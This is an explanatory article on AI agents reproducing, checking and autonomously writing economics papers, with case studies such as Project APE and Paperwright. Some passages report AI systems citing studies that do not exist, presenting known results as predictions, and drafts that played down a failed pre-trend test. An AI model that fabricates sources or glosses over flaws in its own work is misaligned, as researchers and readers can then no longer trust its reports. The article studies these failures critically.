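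The three best agents produced coefficients that had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time and were within the original 95% confidence intervals more than 70% of the time. That is impressive, given that the original code averaged 5,324 lines per paper. But the confidence interval is a lenient test, because it allows for chance differences between samples, and the agents used the same samples as the original papers. For example, Card and Krueger's estimate of 2.76 has a standard error of about 1.36, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 5.4. An agent's code could return 0.5 and still be within that interval, although correct code should return 2.76.

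Kohler and colleagues then had another agent examine every number that missed by more than 2%. It compared the original code with the new code, found where they diverged and traced the difference to one of four sources:

| Source of the difference | Who is at fault |
|---|---|
| The package lacks some of the data | The original authors |
| The paper omits or contradicts what its code does | The original authors |
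| The AI-written description omits or distorts what the paper says | The AI system |
| The agent does not follow the description | The AI system |

Most errors occurred because papers did not fully describe their methods. A smaller share occurred because agents misunderstood or ignored the description. Language models classified the causes of these errors, so a person should check a sample of the classifications before relying on them.

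In the inventor paper that Wiebe examined, for example, the code adds 0.00001 to the citation measure before taking logarithms, but the paper's description of the measure leaves this out. Someone rewriting the code from the text alone would have to choose how to handle patents without citations. Dropping them or adding 1 to every count would fit the text about equally well, but either would give a different estimate from the published one. That mismatch would lead straight to the problem, whereas rerunning the original code would return the published number.

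The harness also affected the results. GPT-5.4 did best in the open-source harness OpenCode, where it used many more tokens, and did worse in OpenAI's own Codex. A failed rewrite is therefore weak evidence against a paper until someone tries again with a more thorough agent.

### Testing other reasonable choices

An agent can also choose its own analysis to test a paper's claim. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 180 studies in psychology, economics and political science. Claude Opus 4.7 was given a claim, the paper and the data, and was run five times per study. The researchers compared effects using Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. On a test with a standard deviation of 100 points, a d of 0.05 is a difference of 5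 points.

The agent reached the original conclusion in 80% of the 169 studies with a usable estimate. Its estimate was within 0.05 of the original in only 24% of them, and within 0.20 in half. Some of the mismatch was to be expected, because the only data available for some studies came from a later replication.

People don't agree closely with published estimates either. CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), in *Same Data, Divergent Results*, summarises a project in which more than 450 researchers reanalysed 100 papers. Their estimates were within 0.05 of the original 34% of the time, and 74% of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion. Holtdirk and colleagues' sample overlaps with that project, so they could compare people and the agent on 82 of the same studies:

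| | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the paper | 95% | 83% |
| Within 0.20 of the original effect | 65% | 66% |
| Within 0.05 of the original effect | 40% | 28% |

These figures do not show that the agent was the better analyst. The human researchers could choose any method they could defend, while the agent was told to test the claim using the paper and the data. If a researcher fixed a flaw in the original method and got a different answer, that answer would count as a mismatch. The agent's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with the human reanalyses, which suggests that it stayed close to the papers.

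The agent hardly used the papers' descriptions of their methods. Its estimates were within 0.05 of the original in 24% of studies when it had the full paper, 24% without the methods section and 22% with only the abstract. In all three cases, it probably ran a conventional analysis of the claim instead of reconstructing the original one. This is a useful robustness test but a poor test of whether a paper describes its methods well enough.

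Robustness tests are most valuable when someone picks them to probe a specific weakness. Gelman (2026), in *A Dutch journalist shoots down an article*, publishes an email from the journalist Jesse Frederik about a 2024 paper on an Italian reform. From 2010, towns with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants had to share public services with other towns. The paper reported that this raised the far-right vote by about 1.5 percentage points in those towns compared with larger ones. Frederik downloaded the replication package and reproduced the main result exactly. He then ran several tests:

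- When he compared only towns close to the 5,000 cutoff, the effect shrank to zero.
- When he pretended that the cutoff was 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 inhabitants, he found significant "effects" each time.
- When he applied the same specification to France, which had no comparable reform, the effect was even larger.

His explanation is that far-right support was already growing faster in small towns for other reasons, and Gelman agrees. An agent could run all these tests in minutes. Frederik ran them because one of the paper's authors had described the study in a book as comparing a village of 4,999 people with one of 5,001, but the main estimate compared all towns below the cutoff with all towns above it. BishopBlog's *Trust in data* (2026) argues more generally that even when an analysis reproduces perfectly, its conclusions may be unjustified if the data are flawed or the method does not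 suit the question.

### Checking 4,452 packages in economics

The largest study of economics papers is by Schwartz and colleagues, who collected every available replication package since 2000 from the five leading general-interest journals. Their workflow reran the calculations and flagged discrepancies in 78% of the articles or their appendices (3,460 of 4,452). Schwartz worked as a contractor for Anthropic on this project, though Anthropic does not endorse the results.

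A discrepancy is a mismatch between a published finding and the workflow's result when trying to reproduce it. It can be trivial. For example, a program that recomputed the New Jersey estimate from the four published averages would get 2.75 instead of the published 2.76, probably because the averages are rounded. A mismatch can also come from a typing error in a table, a simulation that draws new random numbers, a different software version or a mistake by the language model. Schwartz and colleagues use reproduction partly to check whether the workflow interprets the code correctly.

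One mismatch is enough to flag an article, and articles contain a lot of numbers. The 48 papers in Kohler and colleagues' test had an average of 296 filled table cells each, without appendices. Suppose every number independently has a 0.5% chance of a mismatch. The share of papers with at least one is then

1 − 0.995²⁹⁶ ≈ 0.77

The headline figure could therefore be almost the same if 99.5% of the numbers in the literature were reproducible. The real mismatch rate per number may be higher or lower, but we can't tell which from the count of flagged articles. That count is also provisional, because the work is continuing and the computing for appendices is less complete than for the articles.

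*AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes the results of a second exercise, run by The Economist and the company behind the AI referee Refine. Several AI models reviewed 100 papers recently accepted by the top five economics journals, and a person quickly checked the serious findings. The models flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten contained a grave error, which is still a worrying rate for the field's most selective journals.

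Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on single units, such as one person or one country. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing one unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%, though a percentage change can be large simply because the original estimate was small.

If one of the 78 Pennsylvania restaurants in the New Jersey study had lost 30 workers, removing it would change Pennsylvania's average from −2.16 to −1.80 and lower the estimated effect by 0.36 workers (13%), from 2.75 to 2.39. If the original estimate had been 0.10, the same removal would have changed it to −0.26, a change of 360%. Neither 0.10 nor −0.26 would be distinguishable from zero, so the conclusion would stay the same. An article also counts if only one of its many estimates is this sensitive. The result is most useful as a reason to check whether the main estimate is one of the sensitive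 ones, and whether the influential unit is an error or a real case.

### Faster code and new extensions

The same workflow tried to speed up the original calculations. In 496 articles, it made a calculation run more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy. Some gains came from ordinary software engineering, such as processing a whole column of a table at once instead of going row by row, which is often much faster. There were improvements of this kind in 1,535 articles, but they exceeded a factor of ten in only 252.

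Other gains came from better mathematics. A program could estimate the average roll of a die by simulating a million rolls, or it could calculate (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 3.5 directly, which is faster and exact. Schwartz and colleagues found mathematical improvements like this in 1,324 articles, and in 308 of those the improvements increased performance by more than a factor of ten.

Faster code makes later checks more practical. Testing 20 alternative assumptions takes 80 days if each estimation takes four days, but less than a day if each takes an hour. Before running these checks, the researcher should compare the results of the old and new code on the same inputs, because the agent could have made the calculation faster by skipping part of it.

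For 923 articles, the workflow developed an extension that was not in the original but kept its goals and assumptions. This result is harder to interpret than a measured speed-up, because whether an extension is worth having is a matter of judgement. The original authors may have left it out because they did not find it interesting.

Working code also makes it easier to apply a new statistical method to dozens of old papers, which used to require months of preparing other people's code. Xu and Yang ran standard diagnostics on 215 estimates from 92 studies that use instrumental variables, a method that estimates an effect from outside variation such as a lottery. The system handled 55 of the 67 older studies without help, and the other 12 had no available package.

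### A randomised experiment from 2024

The best-designed comparison of people with and without AI is also one of the most outdated. For Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues' *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), 288 researchers took part in replication games between February and November 2024. The organisers randomly assigned them to 103 teams. Some could not use AI, others could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the rest had to let ChatGPT lead. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks:

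| | People only | People with ChatGPT | ChatGPT-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams that used ChatGPT freely got no measurable benefit from it and found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI. However, the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit for reproduction, because teams without AI already reproduced the results 94% of the time. The organisers had chosen results that they could reproduce themselves with small adjustments, such as correcting file paths.

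The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window. Members of the AI-led teams could not read the paper, the data or the code. They uploaded the files to ChatGPT, ran the code it gave them when it could not run the analysis itself, and reported what happened. Participants later described made-up reasoning, long debugging loops and conversations that exceeded the context window.

Later results are much higher than the 37%. Within two years, Claude Code got every task right without human help in 78% of SocSci-Repro-Bench's papers, and Xu and Yang's workflow fully reproduced 94.4% of papers with accessible packages. The papers and scoring differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but other tests also show improvement. In 2024, the best agent on CORE-Bench, an earlier reproduction benchmark, used GPT-4o and solved 19% of the hardest tasks. Error detection has also improved. Willner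 and Yanagizawa-Drott report that the share of planted errors detected rose from about 30% to 99%.

The finding that AI assistance did not help is harder to update, because the later studies test agents working alone and none randomly gives agents to only some researchers. An agent that finds more errors should help a team, but people may check less carefully when they expect the agent to catch errors. Until there is a new experiment, the drop from 1.70 to 0.74 major errors found is a reason for researchers to read the critical lines themselves before they see the agent's list.

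Agents can be useful without outperforming people, because most papers are never checked. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average cost of $365 for reproducing one study at ten leading economics journals. At that price, having people check the 4,452 packages in Schwartz and colleagues' collection would cost about $1.6 million.

### How to reproduce one paper

1. Choose the numbers that support the paper's main claim, such as the estimate, standard error and sample size in one column of a table. Save them outside the agent's folder, and keep the paper out of the folder too.
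2. Check the package for common faults. The Metacheck software described in The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) looks for missing files, file names that no longer match the code, and paths that work only on the author's computer. Its reproducibility check uses no AI and can run locally, which helps if the data are confidential.
3. Have the agent run the original code in a container. It may repair paths and install packages, but it may not change the sample, the variables or the estimation commands. Ask for a commit after every repair, and tell the agent that "cannot be reproduced", with a reason, is an acceptable answer.
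4. Compare the results with the saved numbers using a script that rounds to the published number of decimals. If something differs, run the code again. If the result changes between runs, random numbers are the likely cause. Then check for rounding, software versions and typing errors before suspecting a mistake in the analysis.
5. Start a new session for the rewrite. Give the agent a description of the methods with all results removed and the least processed data in the package, but not the original code. If its estimate differs, compare the two scripts to find out whether the paper, the description or the agent is responsible.
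6. List the robustness tests, with a reason for each, before running any of them. Start with the weakness most likely to undermine the paper's causal claim, as Frederik did with his false cutoffs. Then run the whole list and report every result, including those that support the paper.
7. Send the authors the results and the code before publishing anything. They may know of a corrected package or a data restriction that explains a mismatch. In the final report, give separate verdicts on the rerun, the rewrite and the robustness tests, because a paper can pass one and fail another.

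## Papers produced without human intervention

In most of the work described so far, a person chose the question and looked at the results along the way. A few economists have experimented with giving an AI system a topic or a few settings and letting it write the whole paper without human intervention.

### An early case in finance

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, automated the writing and used conventional code for the statistics. They combined items from company accounts into 31,460 possible predictors of stock returns, of which 17,074 had enough data to test. In the first test, 7,102 of these predicted returns significantly. Only 183 still did after stricter tests and an adjustment for six well-known risk factors, and 96 of those remained after a comparison with more than 200 published predictors. GPT-3.5 Turbo named each of the 96, and Claude 3.5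 Sonnet wrote three papers about each, 288 in total.

The three papers about each predictor report the same numbers but explain them differently. Claude received the finished results and a prompt to write about 300 words of "hypothesis development", so each introduction presents a known result as a prediction. Researchers call this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Novy-Marx and Velikov warn that AI could industrialise it.

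Suppose that companies with fast-growing inventories have low returns. One paper could argue that investors overlook a sign of weak demand, and another that these companies are less risky. Each paper would convince someone who hadn't read the other. A referee would have to ask for a further test to tell the two explanations apart. If investors overlook weak demand, the low returns should come mostly when companies announce disappointing sales.

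Novy-Marx and Velikov accept some explanations that come after the fact. According to legend, Newton thought of gravity after watching an apple fall, but his theory then also explained the motion of the planets. They add that finance journals already encourage HARKing by asking authors for an "economic story". The 288 papers also cite some studies that do not exist, and each cites Novy-Marx at least three times. If Google Scholar counted all these citations to his work, he would gain at least 864.

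### How Project APE writes a paper

The agents in the University of Zurich's Project APE also choose the question and run the analysis. A person only fills in some settings at the start. According to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), these include a policy area, an identification method, modern or historical data, and how much risk to take with the idea. Social Catalyst Lab, which runs the project, describes the rest of the process:

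1. Claude Code proposes research questions, and models from other companies rank them.
2. The agent commits a research plan to git, which records the time, before it starts the analysis.
3. It downloads data from public sources such as the Census Bureau. If the data are not available, it has to switch to another question and may not invent any.
4. It writes and runs the estimation code in R, then drafts the paper.
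5. Other models review the paper's overall approach, theory, tables and figures, and prose, and then write referee reports. The agent revises the paper in response.
6. Automated checks look for fabricated data and test whether the code runs and gives the reported results.

By April 2026, Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.6, though an older version may have produced some of the earlier papers.

Finished papers compete in a tournament against articles from the *American Economic Review* and a sister journal on economic policy. The judge is a Gemini model from Google, because Claude might prefer papers written by Claude. It reads two papers without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote them, and picks the better one. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, in case it favours whichever paper comes first. Zampa (2026) reports in *Following the Crowd* that the judge's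 instructions reward new questions, credible identification and openness about limitations.

A paper cannot reach the top of the ranking with a couple of lucky wins, because the ranking uses each paper's estimated quality minus three times the uncertainty of that estimate. A paper with an estimate of 30 and an uncertainty of 2 scores 24, while one with an estimate of 32 and an uncertainty of 5 scores 17.

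The published papers win nearly all the time. In February 2026, when the archive held 264 papers, the agents' win rate against human work was 3.5%. By mid-April, Zampa could compare 981 AI papers with 41 human ones. Their average Elo ratings, a measure borrowed from chess, were 1263 and 1743. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 480 points means that the weaker side wins about 6% of its matches:

1 / (1 + 10^(480/400)) ≈ 0.06

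AI judges don't always prefer human work. In *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tyler Cowen summarised an experiment by Serafin Grundl in which agents and economists worked on the same causal questions. Their median estimates were similar, but the economists' estimates included more extreme values, and every AI reviewer ranked the economists' submissions last. The result may differ from APE's partly because of the quality of the ideas, since APE's agents had to find their own questions and Grundl's were given theirs. APE's agents also faced tougher competition, because their work was judged against papers published in leading journals.

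### Severe errors in 842 of 1,000 papers

Winning or losing a comparison is weak evidence of whether a paper is correct, because a judge who reads only the finished text can't see errors such as a merge that dropped every county in California. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott therefore ran an AI verifier on the first 1,000 papers, which the agents wrote between January and April 2026. Every paper had errors, and 842 had at least one severe error, according to totals that The Economist published in November in an article Cowen quotes.

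Some of the severe errors invalidated a paper's main result, but the totals do not show which kinds of error were most common. In September, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott were still analysing the scans. A breakdown by type would help anyone trying to fix such a system, because mismatched numbers are much easier to catch than an unfair comparison group.

Nearly all of these papers had passed the project's reviews, which are required to enter the tournament, and 981 had been in at least one match by mid-April. A paper could pass and still contain errors, because even the best verifiers in February would probably have missed at least one error in a paper with five. The agent may also have made new errors while revising.

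The verifier that scanned the papers also makes mistakes. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) shows that an automated count of errors can be misleading. A widely shared post reported 872 "major errors" that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified in published astrophysics papers. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few. The first on the list was an objection to a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. Many of the other "errors" were also the AI's mistakes, which experts could spot quickly.

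False alarms could explain why not one APE paper came out clean, because a single false alarm is enough to spoil a paper's record. They are much less likely to explain away the 842. Suppose the verifier flags 99% of the papers that have a severe error but also half of those that don't. If s is the true number of papers with a severe error, then

842 = 0.99 × s + 0.5 × (1,000 − s)

which gives s ≈ 698. Even with a verifier that bad, about 70% of the papers would have a severe error.

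Newer agents should do better than those of early 2026, but a recent test in other sciences is not encouraging. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a benchmark in which nine agents wrote 135 papers. Reviewers found integrity defects in 114 of them, and only three agents produced any that passed the integrity review. No paper met all the criteria scientists set.

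Project APE itself warns against using its papers for policy, because none has been through peer review, as Social Catalyst Lab states.

### Why the audit of journal articles is not a fair comparison

A natural question is how many severe errors economists make. The Economist and Refine's audit of journal articles looks like an answer, but it differs from the APE scan in almost every respect:

| | APE scan | Refine's audit |
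|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,000 by agents | 100 by economists, chosen at random |
| Selection before the check | AI reviews | Acceptance by a top-five journal, January to September 2026 |
| Who checked | An AI verifier | Several AI models, then a person who looked over the serious findings |
| Papers with a serious error | 842 (84%) | One in ten |

The human check can greatly lower the reported error rate. If the models had flagged a grave error in 40 of the 100 papers and the person had dismissed the flags on 30 of them, the reported rate would be 10%. The APE total has not been reduced in this way. The two exercises also use different definitions, so an error that counts as severe in one might not count as grave in the other.

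Selection by journals may matter even more. Top journals reject most submissions and make authors revise the rest, often for years. If a journal received the 1,000 APE papers, accepted 5% of them and could recognise the sound ones, it could fill all 50 places from the 158 papers without a severe error, and none of its published papers would have one. A fairer test would run the same verifier on APE papers and on working papers that economists have not yet submitted anywhere, without telling the people who check the findings which papers came from APE.

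The 4,158 issues the audit flagged are even harder to interpret. Princeton's (2025) summary of a talk by Refine's co-founder Ben Golub describes a tool that looks for unclear writing and inconsistencies as well as errors in mathematics and empirical strategy. The problems in the audit that were not grave concerned interpretation or mismatches between tables and text. Refine also sells this kind of review, so it has an interest in showing that published papers need one.

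Agents probably make more severe errors than economists who publish in top journals, because the gap between 84% and 10% is too large for the differences in method to explain easily. But we can't tell from the audit how agents compare with an ordinary economist writing a first draft.

### Paperwright

Jason Furman's system, Paperwright, dates from August 2026 and is meant to need even less from its user. In the interview *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (Furman 2026), he describes typing one sentence that morning about what Britain's minimum-wage increase did to jobs, incomes and poverty. Three hours later, after teaching a class and eating lunch, he had a 90-page paper.

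Claude does all the work in between. It finds a question, reads the literature, gathers data, runs the analysis, writes the paper and assembles a replication package. Furman built in three safeguards.

The first is an analysis plan that Claude writes and the system time-stamps before there are any results. One of the five papers on Furman's site, about who absorbs new US government debt and how that affects interest rates, shows why this is useful. Its planned test relied on surprises in the Treasury's announcements of how much it would borrow. The test failed because the Treasury had signalled its intentions so well that the announcements contained almost no news. The paper reports this failure in full, whereas an agent without a plan could have dropped the test without mentioning it.

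The second safeguard is blind peer review by simulated referees. The third traces every number, quotation and citation back to its source, and a paper with a number that can't be traced is not released. Tracing should stop most invented references of the kind Novy-Marx and Velikov found, but like any check of a paper against its own output, it misses mistakes already in the results.

Nobody has published an error rate for Paperwright, so it is too early to say whether these safeguards work better than APE's reviews. Furman describes the five papers as unverified, unedited experiments that may contain mistakes.

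### Do data centres raise household electricity prices?

A 65-page Paperwright paper from October 2, 2026 is about whether electricity gets more expensive after a county's first data centre opens. The prompt, about 200 words long, specified the question, the source of the price data, the comparison with counties that had no data centre yet, and two modern difference-in-differences estimators plus an older one as a benchmark. It also required a theoretical model with at least three propositions. In case there was no effect, the prompt included the line "a precise null is a finding" and called for an account of what the estimate ruled out in dollars on a household bill.

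Nobody intervened after that, but the prompt had already specified many of the research decisions, so the paper mainly tests unsupervised implementation. The one-sentence request about Britain's minimum wage left far more of these decisions to the system.

No public list gives the opening date of every data centre, so Claude estimated the dates from air-pollution permits, which data centres need for their backup diesel generators. By these estimates, 182 counties got their first data centre between 2001 and 2024. Over the following six years, household prices in those counties changed by −0.4 log points (about −0.4%) relative to the other counties, with a standard error of 0.7. An ordinary 95% interval would run from about −1.8 to +1.0. The paper gives a more cautious range of roughly −5 to +4.5, which probably allows for some departure from parallel trends.

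For a household that pays $150 a month, the ordinary interval runs from a saving of about $2.60 a month to an increase of about $1.50. The cautious range runs from a saving of $7.30 to an increase of $6.90 (about $83 a year). Whether the result is a precise null depends on which range the reader trusts. The paper rules out a large increase in household bills, but not a smaller one that a family would still notice.

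Average industrial prices fell where the data centre was large. The paper attributes this to a change in the mix of customers rather than a shift of costs between groups. Suppose a county's factories buy 100 units of electricity at 8 cents each, and a data centre then buys another 100 at 6 cents. The average industrial price falls from 8 to 7 cents, although the factories still pay 8.

Two rounds of simulated refereeing left two problems open. One is that the main estimate compares counties, but utilities set the prices. If a utility charges the same price in two counties and a data centre in one of them forces it to charge 3% more, the price rises by 3% in both, so comparing the two counties would show no effect. Comparing utilities in the main estimate would avoid this.

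The other open problem is how much electricity each data centre uses. A small data centre would hardly affect a utility's costs, so averaging over all sizes could hide an effect of the large ones. Data centres missing from the permits could also make the estimated effect too small, as mislabelled jobs do in a wage regression. Public records do not give the electricity use of individual data centres, so someone would have to request it from the utilities or the owners.

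## Choosing the question and defending the identification

Paperwright's simulated referees left two problems open. Someone who knows electricity markets has to judge whether those problems undermine the result, because better code can't solve them. Before that, someone had to decide that household bills were worth studying.

Any causal study requires judgements about whether the answer matters, whether the data measure the concept, and whether the causal assumption is believable.

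### Judging a question

According to *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research*, economists choosing among a system's ideas weigh whether the question is new, whether the available data and methods can answer it, and what an answer would contribute. Agents can do much of the work of judging whether a question is answerable. In *HLER*, Zhu and Wang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 propose questions for three datasets. When it first saw the variables and summary statistics, 69 of its 79 questions (87%) were feasible. When it knew only the dataset's name and a broad topic, 34 of 82 (41%) were feasible, and the most common problem was that a question relied on a variable the dataset did not contain.

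A feasible question can still be pointless. Economic theory predicted that New Jersey's minimum wage would destroy jobs, and politicians were arguing about such laws, so finding either that it did or that it didn't would have been useful. An agent could just as easily estimate the law's effect on restaurants' opening hours, but the result would change few people's minds about minimum wages.

The right measure also depends on the study's purpose. Suppose a restaurant responds to the law by cutting ten part-timers from 20 hours a week to 15. Card and Krueger's measure still counts them as five full-time workers, although their total hours have fallen by a quarter. This measure is acceptable for studying how many people have jobs but not what they earn.

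### Why data cannot prove parallel trends

The estimated effect of New Jersey's law is the observed gain of 0.59 workers per restaurant minus the change that the researcher assumes would have happened anyway:

| Assumed change in New Jersey without the law | Implied effect of the law |
|---|---|
| −2.16 (same as Pennsylvania) | +2.75 |
| 0 | +0.59 |
| +0.59 | 0 |
| +2.00 | −1.41 |

All four rows fit the survey equally well. Interviewing more restaurants would measure the changes in both states more precisely but would not show which row is right.

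With data from earlier years, a researcher can check whether employment in the two states moved together before the law. Card and Krueger's survey had only one wave before the increase, so it did not allow this test. The test can also miss a real difference in trends. If the two states' trends differed by 2 workers per restaurant, enough to explain most of the estimate, a test with the same standard error as the main result (1.36) would detect the difference only about 31% of the time. Even ten years of parallel trends would not rule out a shock around the time the law took effect. For example, a large factory near the Pennsylvania restaurants could have closed in the spring of 1992.

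The law's history provides evidence about the assumption that the survey does not. Card and Krueger recount that New Jersey passed the increase in early 1990, before the state's economy slipped into recession, so legislators did not choose April 1992 based on how well restaurants were doing at the time. But restaurants also had two years to prepare. If some had already cut jobs by February 1992, the first wave of the survey would have missed those losses. On the other hand, in March 1992 the legislature tried to soften the increase, so some owners may have waited to see what happened.

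### Why data cannot prove an exclusion restriction

An instrumental variable has the same kind of gap. From December 1969, the US government drew birthdays at random to decide which young men to draft first. Men with low lottery numbers were more likely to serve in the military, and Joshua Angrist used this in a 1990 study of how service affected later earnings. Comparing veterans with other men would be misleading, because men who volunteer differ from those who don't. The lottery number is random, but it identifies the effect of service only if it affected earnings through service alone. Economists call this assumption the exclusion restriction.

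Suppose, with invented figures, that a low number raises the share of men who serve by 15 percentage points and lowers average earnings by $300 a year. If the whole difference comes from service, the effect per man who served because of the lottery is

−$300 / 0.15 = −$2,000

But college students could postpone service until 1971, so a low number also gave men a reason to enrol. Suppose the extra education raised the group's average earnings by $60. Service must then have lowered them by $360, and the effect is

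−$360 / 0.15 = −$2,400

Dividing by 0.15 turns a $60 side effect into a $400 error. The data show only the total difference of $300, the sum of the effect through service and the effect through everything else. No test can split that total without a further assumption. Controlling for education would not solve the problem, because veterans received government money for college, so part of their education resulted from their service.

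### Tests, threats and the decision to believe

An agent can do a lot of the work that goes into defending an assumption:

| | Minimum wage | Draft lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it can run | Earlier trends, false dates for the law | College enrolment by lottery number, earnings of women with the same birthdays |
| History it can find | When and why the state passed the law | Rules for postponing service |
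| Threats it can list | Early job cuts, local shocks in Pennsylvania | More education, employers avoiding men likely to be drafted |
| What someone must decide | Whether New Jersey would have changed as Pennsylvania did | Whether the other routes are small enough to ignore |

Women are a useful comparison because the draft did not apply to them. If women whose birthdays drew low numbers also earned less, something other than the draft would be affecting earnings. Even if they didn't, men with low numbers might still have stayed in college longer to avoid the draft, which could also have affected their earnings.

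*pAI-Econ-claude* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a good rule for such cases, that a checker without an oracle may diagnose problems but may not certify the work as correct. An oracle is a reliable source of right answers, such as a proof checker. An agent can report that earlier trends diverged, but finding no divergence doesn't prove that the identification is sound.

Models can also explain away the problems they do find. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe a run in which their system studied whether a Chinese health-insurance scheme for rural residents reduced inflammation. The system compared rural and urban people, and a standard test showed that the two groups' trends already differed before the scheme (t = −4). The first drafts played this down and suggested that restricting the sample might fix it. The system's later reviews treated it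 as a serious flaw, and the researcher in charge refused to approve the paper.

In another run, the system used machine learning to estimate whether a different insurance scheme made older people spend more on outpatient care. People often joined that scheme when they retired, and ill health can cause retirement. Illness, rather than the scheme, could therefore have raised their spending, and a more sophisticated estimator would not rule this out.

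It helps to ask the agent for the strongest case against an assumption before there are any estimates, because a result that looks right makes the assumption easier to accept. The researcher can also ask how large a violation would overturn the conclusion. In the New Jersey example, the two states' trends would have had to differ by 2.75 workers per restaurant for the true effect to be zero. People who know the states can argue about whether a difference that large is plausible, which is easier than arguing about whether the trends were exactly parallel.

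### Do agents need a well-trodden topic?

If agents mainly reuse what others have done, their papers should be better on topics that already have a large literature. Zampa tested this on the APE papers. A language model converted each paper's abstract, along with 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000, into a list of numbers, so that abstracts on similar subjects have similar numbers. Zampa then found the 100 closest abstracts to each paper and calculated

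literature support = average of exp((s − 1)/τ)

where s is the similarity of two abstracts (1 if they are identical) and τ controls how quickly less similar abstracts lose weight. With τ = 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.37 to the sum before averaging, and one with a similarity of 0.7 adds only 0.05. A paper on minimum wages and employment would probably score high, because it has many close neighbours.

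Among AI papers, one standard deviation more literature support was associated with 45 more Elo points in the APE tournament (95% interval 7 to 83). A 45-point advantage would give a paper a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one, and is less than a tenth of the 480-point gap between AI and human papers.

For human papers, the figure was 11 points, with an interval from −34 to 56. That interval includes the 45 points found for AI papers, so 41 papers are too few to support The Economist's claim, in the article that Cowen quotes, that people do equally well however large the literature is. Zampa tested the difference between the two groups directly and found it statistically significant for only one of the tournament's two scores. Zampa also acknowledges that the AI judge might prefer familiar topics, so the study suggests but does not establish that agents depend on existing work more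 than people do.

### Ideas or execution

Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, tried to measure how much of the gap between APE's papers and published ones comes from the ideas. The study covers 912 AI papers and 41 human ones. A language model condensed each abstract and introduction into a paragraph of 120 to 150 words with the question, the identification strategy and the intended contribution, but no results. Two small models trained on past publication outcomes then estimated the probability that the idea belonged in a top journal. Separately, a Gemini model read the full papers and rated their execution:

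| | AI papers | Human papers | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a top-tier idea | 16.5% | 47.1% | 2.23 |
| Execution, out of 5 | 3.84 | 4.38 | 0.90 |

Li attributes 71% of the quality gap between AI and human papers to ideas (2.23/(2.23 + 0.90)). Within execution, AI papers did about as well as human ones on robustness checks and worst on explaining why an effect occurs. They also varied much less in method, with 74% using difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of human papers. An agent that looks for policy changes to study with one method will miss questions that need a different one.

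The 71% figure is less reliable than it looks. The models that scored the ideas had learned what journals publish, and journals had already selected the human papers. The models also seem to have scored those papers too high. One put 30 of the 41 in the top tier, although only 9 came from a journal in that tier and the other 32 from one in the tier below. The execution score comes from a model that read only the text, so it would have missed many of the coding and data errors behind the severe flaws in most APE papers. The true gap in execution is therefore probably larger than the measured one.

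The tournament results also fit the headline poorly, because a paper's rank was more closely correlated with its execution score (0.40) than with its idea score (0.22). The idea score also covers the identification strategy, so a low score could reflect either a dull question or a weak comparison group.

Other evidence does support the view that choosing questions is the harder part. In the experiment that Marginal Revolution summarised, agents were given the questions, and their median estimates were similar to economists'. In November, Hall and Myers tested models on empirical political economy for *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026). The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This test is more recent than the APE papers, and suggests that models are improving faster at designing studies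 than at choosing what to study.

### Human decisions and fixed code

Zhu and colleagues tested whether human decisions make automated research more reliable. In one version of their system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did everything, including writing the code for data preparation and estimation. In the other, fixed R code did the data work, and a person made three decisions: which question to study, whether the identification was acceptable, and whether to approve the paper. Each version ran 100 times on four health and population datasets. Three experts judged the results and found critical failures in 72% of the fully automated runs and 16% of the others.

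This comparison changes two things at once, so it does not show what the human decisions achieved. A further 80 runs, 20 for each combination, separate them. The table shows the share of runs with a critical failure:

| | Human decisions | No human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

On average, fixed code lowered the failure rate by 30 percentage points (95% interval roughly 9 to 51) and human decisions lowered it by 20 (roughly −1 to 41). The intervals are wide because there were so few runs, and the effect of human decisions could be due to chance. Despite the paper's title, the evidence is stronger for fixed code than for human attention.

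Zhu and colleagues suggest that human decisions and fixed code reinforce each other, but in percentage points, human decisions helped less when the code was fixed. They prevented 25 failures per 100 runs without fixed code and 15 with it. Both may catch some of the same errors, although the difference is well within the range of chance.

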